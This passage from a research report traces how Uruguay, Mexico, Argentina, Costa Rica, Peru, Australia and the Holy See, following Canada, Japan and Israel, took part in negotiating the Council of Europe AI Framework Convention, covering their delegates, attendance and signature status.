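This helps explain why signing carried little risk for Israel, but not why Israel joined the talks. Sabbah attended the first plenary in April 2022, a year and a half before the war began. Israeli officials also had little reason to fear that the treaty would apply to their armed forces. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, and Article 3(4) of the convention also excludes it, separately from the exemption for national security. The national security exemption probably mattered more for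 Israel's domestic security agencies, whose work does not always count as defence.

### After signature

By October 2026, none of the three countries had declared how it would deal with private companies, according to the Dutch treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

Canada, Japan and Israel can wait until they ratify the convention to choose between applying Chapters II to VI to private actors and taking other appropriate measures. A government that argued for this choice in the negotiation can still decide to apply the treaty to its companies. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply these chapters to private actors, and the EU did the same on ratification, through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures.

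All three states continued to attend the CAI. The Council of Europe list for November 2025 has six delegates for Canada, seven for Japan and two for Israel. Fairchild, Iida and Sabbah are no longer among them. The first delegates listed are Kendrick Lo, a justice department lawyer, for Canada; Shigeta Oeda, ambassador and permanent observer, for Japan; and Orel Shriki Ben Zvi, of the justice ministry's technology law section, for Israel. Japan's delegation also included a defence ministry official and Fumiko Kudo, an Osaka University academic who belonged to a Cabinet Office study group on AI regulation.

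## The Latin American states, Australia and the Holy See

Uruguay signed the Framework Convention on 2 September 2025. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See had still not signed in late October 2026. None of the six is known to have officially explained why.

The seven also have no known position on whether the treaty should bind private companies. Hoxtell does not name any of them among the states that backed the American negotiators. The drafting group met in private, however, so they may not have been neutral.

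The table gives the first-listed delegate on five Council of Europe lists, the last two of which date from after the negotiation. "Nobody" means the state has an entry but sent no representative, and a dash means it has no entry.

| State | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | March 2024 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Sosa | Sosa | Sosa | Sosa | Sosa |
| Mexico | Antonio de la Garza | Antonio de la Garza | Antonio de la Garza | Antonio de la Garza | Pizano Cejka |
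| Argentina | Mattausch | Mattausch | Mattausch | Mattausch | Mattausch |
| Costa Rica | Cubillo Miranda | Cubillo Miranda | Cubillo Miranda | Cubillo Miranda | Gutiérrez Ruiz |
| Peru | Chuquihuara | Bravo | Bravo | Nobody | – |
| Australia | – | Munro | Hevey | Nobody | – |
| Holy See | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Gové |

### Uruguay

#### The delegates

Gonzalo Sosa probably led the Uruguayan delegation. He manages the country's data protection authority and is legal secretary of its e-government agency, AGESIC, according to the Council of Europe list for March 2024. The two previous lists describe Sosa and his colleagues as foreign ministry officers, perhaps because the ministry registered them.

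The same four colleagues appear with Sosa on all five lists. Lylian Massarino is a legal adviser at the data protection authority, Graciela Romero manages the authority for access to public information, and Virginia Pardo and Tania da Rosa work at AGESIC. None of the other six states had such a stable delegation.

These officials' agencies would probably do much of the work of applying the treaty in Uruguay. Under Uruguay's data protection law, the data protection authority already supervises both public bodies and companies. That experience could have made a treaty covering companies less daunting, but it does not show which model Sosa supported in Strasbourg.

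#### Signature

Enrique Emilio Loedel Soca, Uruguay's ambassador to France, signed the convention in Strasbourg. Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general, attended, according to the Council of Europe (2025). CADE's *Uruguay becomes first Latin American country to sign global AI treaty* says Uruguay joined 16 other countries and the EU, but the treaty database lists 15 other countries and the EU as signatories at that date.

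Uruguay's reasons for signing are unclear, but a conference in Madrid three days later could plausibly explain the date. The conference marked the first anniversary of the treaty's opening for signature, and the Council of Europe's *Madrid conference marks the first anniversary of the opening of AI treaty* (2025) includes Uruguay in its count of signatories. Signing that week gave the organisers a new non-European signatory to announce, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

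Uruguay also had experience of joining Council of Europe treaties, having become the first non-European party to the data protection convention in 2013. Sosa's team negotiated the AI treaty under President Luis Lacalle Pou, and the ambassador signed it six months after Yamandú Orsi, from a rival party, took office. This suggests that the treaty had support from more than one party.

By late October 2026 Uruguay, like Canada, Japan and Israel, had neither ratified the convention nor declared how it would deal with private companies.

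### Outreach in Latin America

The Council of Europe's most important step in the region was probably admitting Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay to the CAI in 2023, which also gave them the right to sign the convention immediately. Uruguay signed after its officials had followed the committee's work for nearly two years. There is no direct evidence that any particular visit, meeting or offer of help persuaded Uruguay to sign.

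Outreach continued after Uruguay signed. A diplomat from Ecuador, by then an observer state, joined the CAI's November 2025 meeting by video link. Waldemar Gonçalves, head of Brazil's data protection authority, took part in a hearing at the same meeting, as did speakers from Asia and Africa. The Council of Europe list for the meeting records their names but not what they said.

Brazil and Ecuador cannot sign the treaty soon, even if they are interested, because neither took part in the negotiation. Until the treaty is in force, the only Latin American countries that can still sign are Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru.

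Those four already had ties to the Council of Europe. Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru, for instance, are parties to its cybercrime convention. Familiarity with the organisation may have helped Uruguay to sign, but the others have not signed. The four states that signed between December 2025 and June 2026 (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania) are all Council of Europe members.

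### Mexico

Mexico attended all eight negotiating plenaries for which there are lists, almost always through its mission in Strasbourg. Five different people come first in its entry:

- **April 2022:** Noemí Hernández Téllez, deputy permanent observer
- **September 2022 and January 2023:** Eva Pizano Cejka, deputy to the permanent observer
- **February 2023:** José Alfonso Suárez del Real y Aguilera, ambassador and permanent observer
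- **April 2023:** Franco Bavoni, of Mexico's federal electoral tribunal
- **October 2023 to March 2024:** Lydia Antonio de la Garza, deputy permanent observer

The Council of Europe list for April 2022 gives Hernández Téllez's title as "Chargée d'affaires AI". Here "AI" almost certainly stands for *ad interim*, meaning she was temporarily running the mission. The French version changes it to "IA", the French abbreviation for artificial intelligence, which makes her look like an AI specialist.

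Pizano Cejka was Mexico's most regular delegate. She is on every negotiating list except the one for January 2024, and she was the only Mexican delegate on the Council of Europe's list for September 2022. Antonio de la Garza held a more senior post and is more likely to have led the delegation in the final months. The ambassador was senior to both, but he is listed only for February and April 2023.

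Mexico seldom sent specialists. The January 2023 list (Council of Europe, 2023) includes an adviser on emerging technologies and a coordinator for global issues, but neither appears again. Nobody from Mexico's data protection authority appears on any of the lists, whereas Uruguay and Argentina both sent data protection officials.

The electoral tribunal had a second link to the talks. José Luis Vargas Valdez, one of its judges, attended in February 2023 and March 2024 as a member of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, so he did not represent the Mexican government. Bavoni was part of Mexico's delegation. The Council of Europe list that appears to date from April 2023 puts him first and the ambassador second, which is weak evidence that he led the delegation.

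Mexico continued to attend after the negotiation. Antonio de la Garza and Pizano Cejka were present in November 2024, and Pizano Cejka came alone a year later.

### Argentina

Gabriela Mattausch, a legal adviser in the foreign ministry's directorate for human security, innovation and international technological affairs, is the most likely leader of Argentina's delegation. Later lists describe her as a diplomat and the country's "focal point" for the committee. Violeta Paulero, of the agency for data protection and access to public information, also attended in October 2023, January 2024 and March 2024.

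Argentina changed government during the talks. Javier Milei became president on 10 December 2023, two days after the eighth plenary ended. Mattausch and Paulero, the officials who knew the text, kept their places. It is not known whether their instructions changed.

Argentine officials remained interested after the treaty was finished. The Council of Europe list for November 2024 has ten Argentines, more than during the negotiation. The ten included officials from the justice ministry, the data protection agency and the secretariat for innovation, science and technology. Eight Argentines joined the November 2025 meeting online.

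Milei's government is not known to have given his general dislike of regulation as the reason for the missing signature, and Argentina's large delegations show that it had not simply abandoned the committee.

### Costa Rica

Government lawyers represented Costa Rica in the negotiation. Juan Carlos Cubillo Miranda of the Attorney General's Office was the only delegate in October 2023, and Karolina Monge Ariola, a lawyer from the same office, joined him in January and March 2024. No official from the foreign ministry or a ministry responsible for technology is listed with them.

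Cubillo Miranda appears in the lists as a "deputy prosecutor", probably a loose translation. Costa Rica's Attorney General's Office advises the state and represents it in court, while a separate body in the judiciary prosecutes crimes. His presence therefore suggests that Costa Rica was interested in the legal obligations the treaty would create, rather than in criminal justice.

Costa Rica's criminal prosecutors joined later. The head of the cybercrime unit attended in November 2024, and his successor joined online a year later. By then the foreign ministry was also taking part. Its deputy director of foreign policy, Eugenia Gutiérrez Ruiz, comes first on the November 2025 list. The list marks all five Costa Ricans as online except Shara Duncan, who heads the ministry's department for international law and human rights. The ministry's involvement could be a step towards signature, but no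 public statement confirms this.

### Peru

Peru began with a senior delegation. Luis Chuquihuara, its ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, is listed first in October 2023, and his deputy, Pedro Bravo, second. Bravo is listed first in January 2024 and was the only delegate in March. His title of "Minister" is a diplomatic rank below ambassador and does not mean he belonged to the government.

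In October 2023 the delegation included Paul Rivas, undersecretary for digital policy and regulation, and three legal advisers from the same secretariat. One of the advisers, Rommel Infante, attended in January. Nobody from the secretariat appears on the March list, so Bravo was apparently alone when states settled how the treaty would treat companies, though he may have had instructions from Lima.

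In July 2023 Peru passed a law to promote the use of AI, and Rivas's secretariat was responsible for carrying it out. In September 2025 the government approved detailed rules under that law for public bodies and companies. These rules came 18 months after the negotiation, so they are not evidence of what Bravo argued there.

Peru sent nobody to the November 2024 meeting and is not on the list for November 2025. It may have stopped taking part, or the later list, which has a different format, may omit observer states that did not register.

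### Australia

The order of names is a particularly poor guide to who led the Australian delegation. Elise Munro, a senior policy officer in the foreign ministry, comes first on the Council of Europe list that appears to date from January 2024. Victoria Coakley, a director in the same ministry, and Tristan Rendall, a director in the industry department, held higher posts but are listed below her. On the March list, Munro comes second, after David Hevey, who was first secretary for cyber and digital affairs at Australia's mission to the United Nations in Geneva.

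Hevey is the most likely leader of the delegation at the final plenary, but there is no evidence that he led it earlier. Coakley, Rendall and the two other officials from the industry department were no longer on the list by March.

The industry department was also working on Australia's domestic AI policy. In January 2024, the week before the ninth plenary, the government said it was considering mandatory safeguards for companies that developed or used AI in high-risk settings. In December 2025 it published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead.

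Neither policy reveals Australia's position in Strasbourg. A government considering rules for companies could still have supported the opt-in model to keep its choices open, as Canada did.

Australia took part in the CAI only briefly. It joined late in the negotiation, sent nobody in November 2024 and has no entry for November 2025.

### The Holy See

#### Attendance

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, was the Holy See's only delegate at the April 2022, January 2023 and April 2023 meetings. He also advised Pope Francis on AI. In February 2023 the Holy See sent Lucilla Viola, a trainee at its Strasbourg mission, according to the Council of Europe list for that meeting.

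The Holy See sent no delegate in September 2022, October 2023, January 2024 or March 2024. The March 2024 meeting was the final plenary, where states settled the dispute over companies. Benanti was probably the Holy See's main representative while it took part, but he attended alone, so "head of delegation" would overstate his role.

#### The Vatican and a binding treaty

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis urged the "global community of nations" to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI "in its many forms". The message is dated 8 December 2023, the last day of the CAI's eighth plenary.

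The pope's wording is broad enough to include private companies, but he did not address the choice between the opt-in and opt-out models. He called for a global agreement and did not endorse the Council of Europe's draft. His appeal is good evidence that the Vatican favoured binding international rules, but weak evidence of what it wanted from this negotiation.

Benanti's own position on the treaty is harder to establish, because he has made no known public statement on how the Framework Convention should treat companies. He helped shape the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles that the Vatican launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. The Rome Call shows that the Vatican was willing to work directly with technology companies, but not whether Benanti thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

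The Holy See returned to the committee in November 2025, when it sent Father Gové, a researcher at the AI and Humanity Lab.
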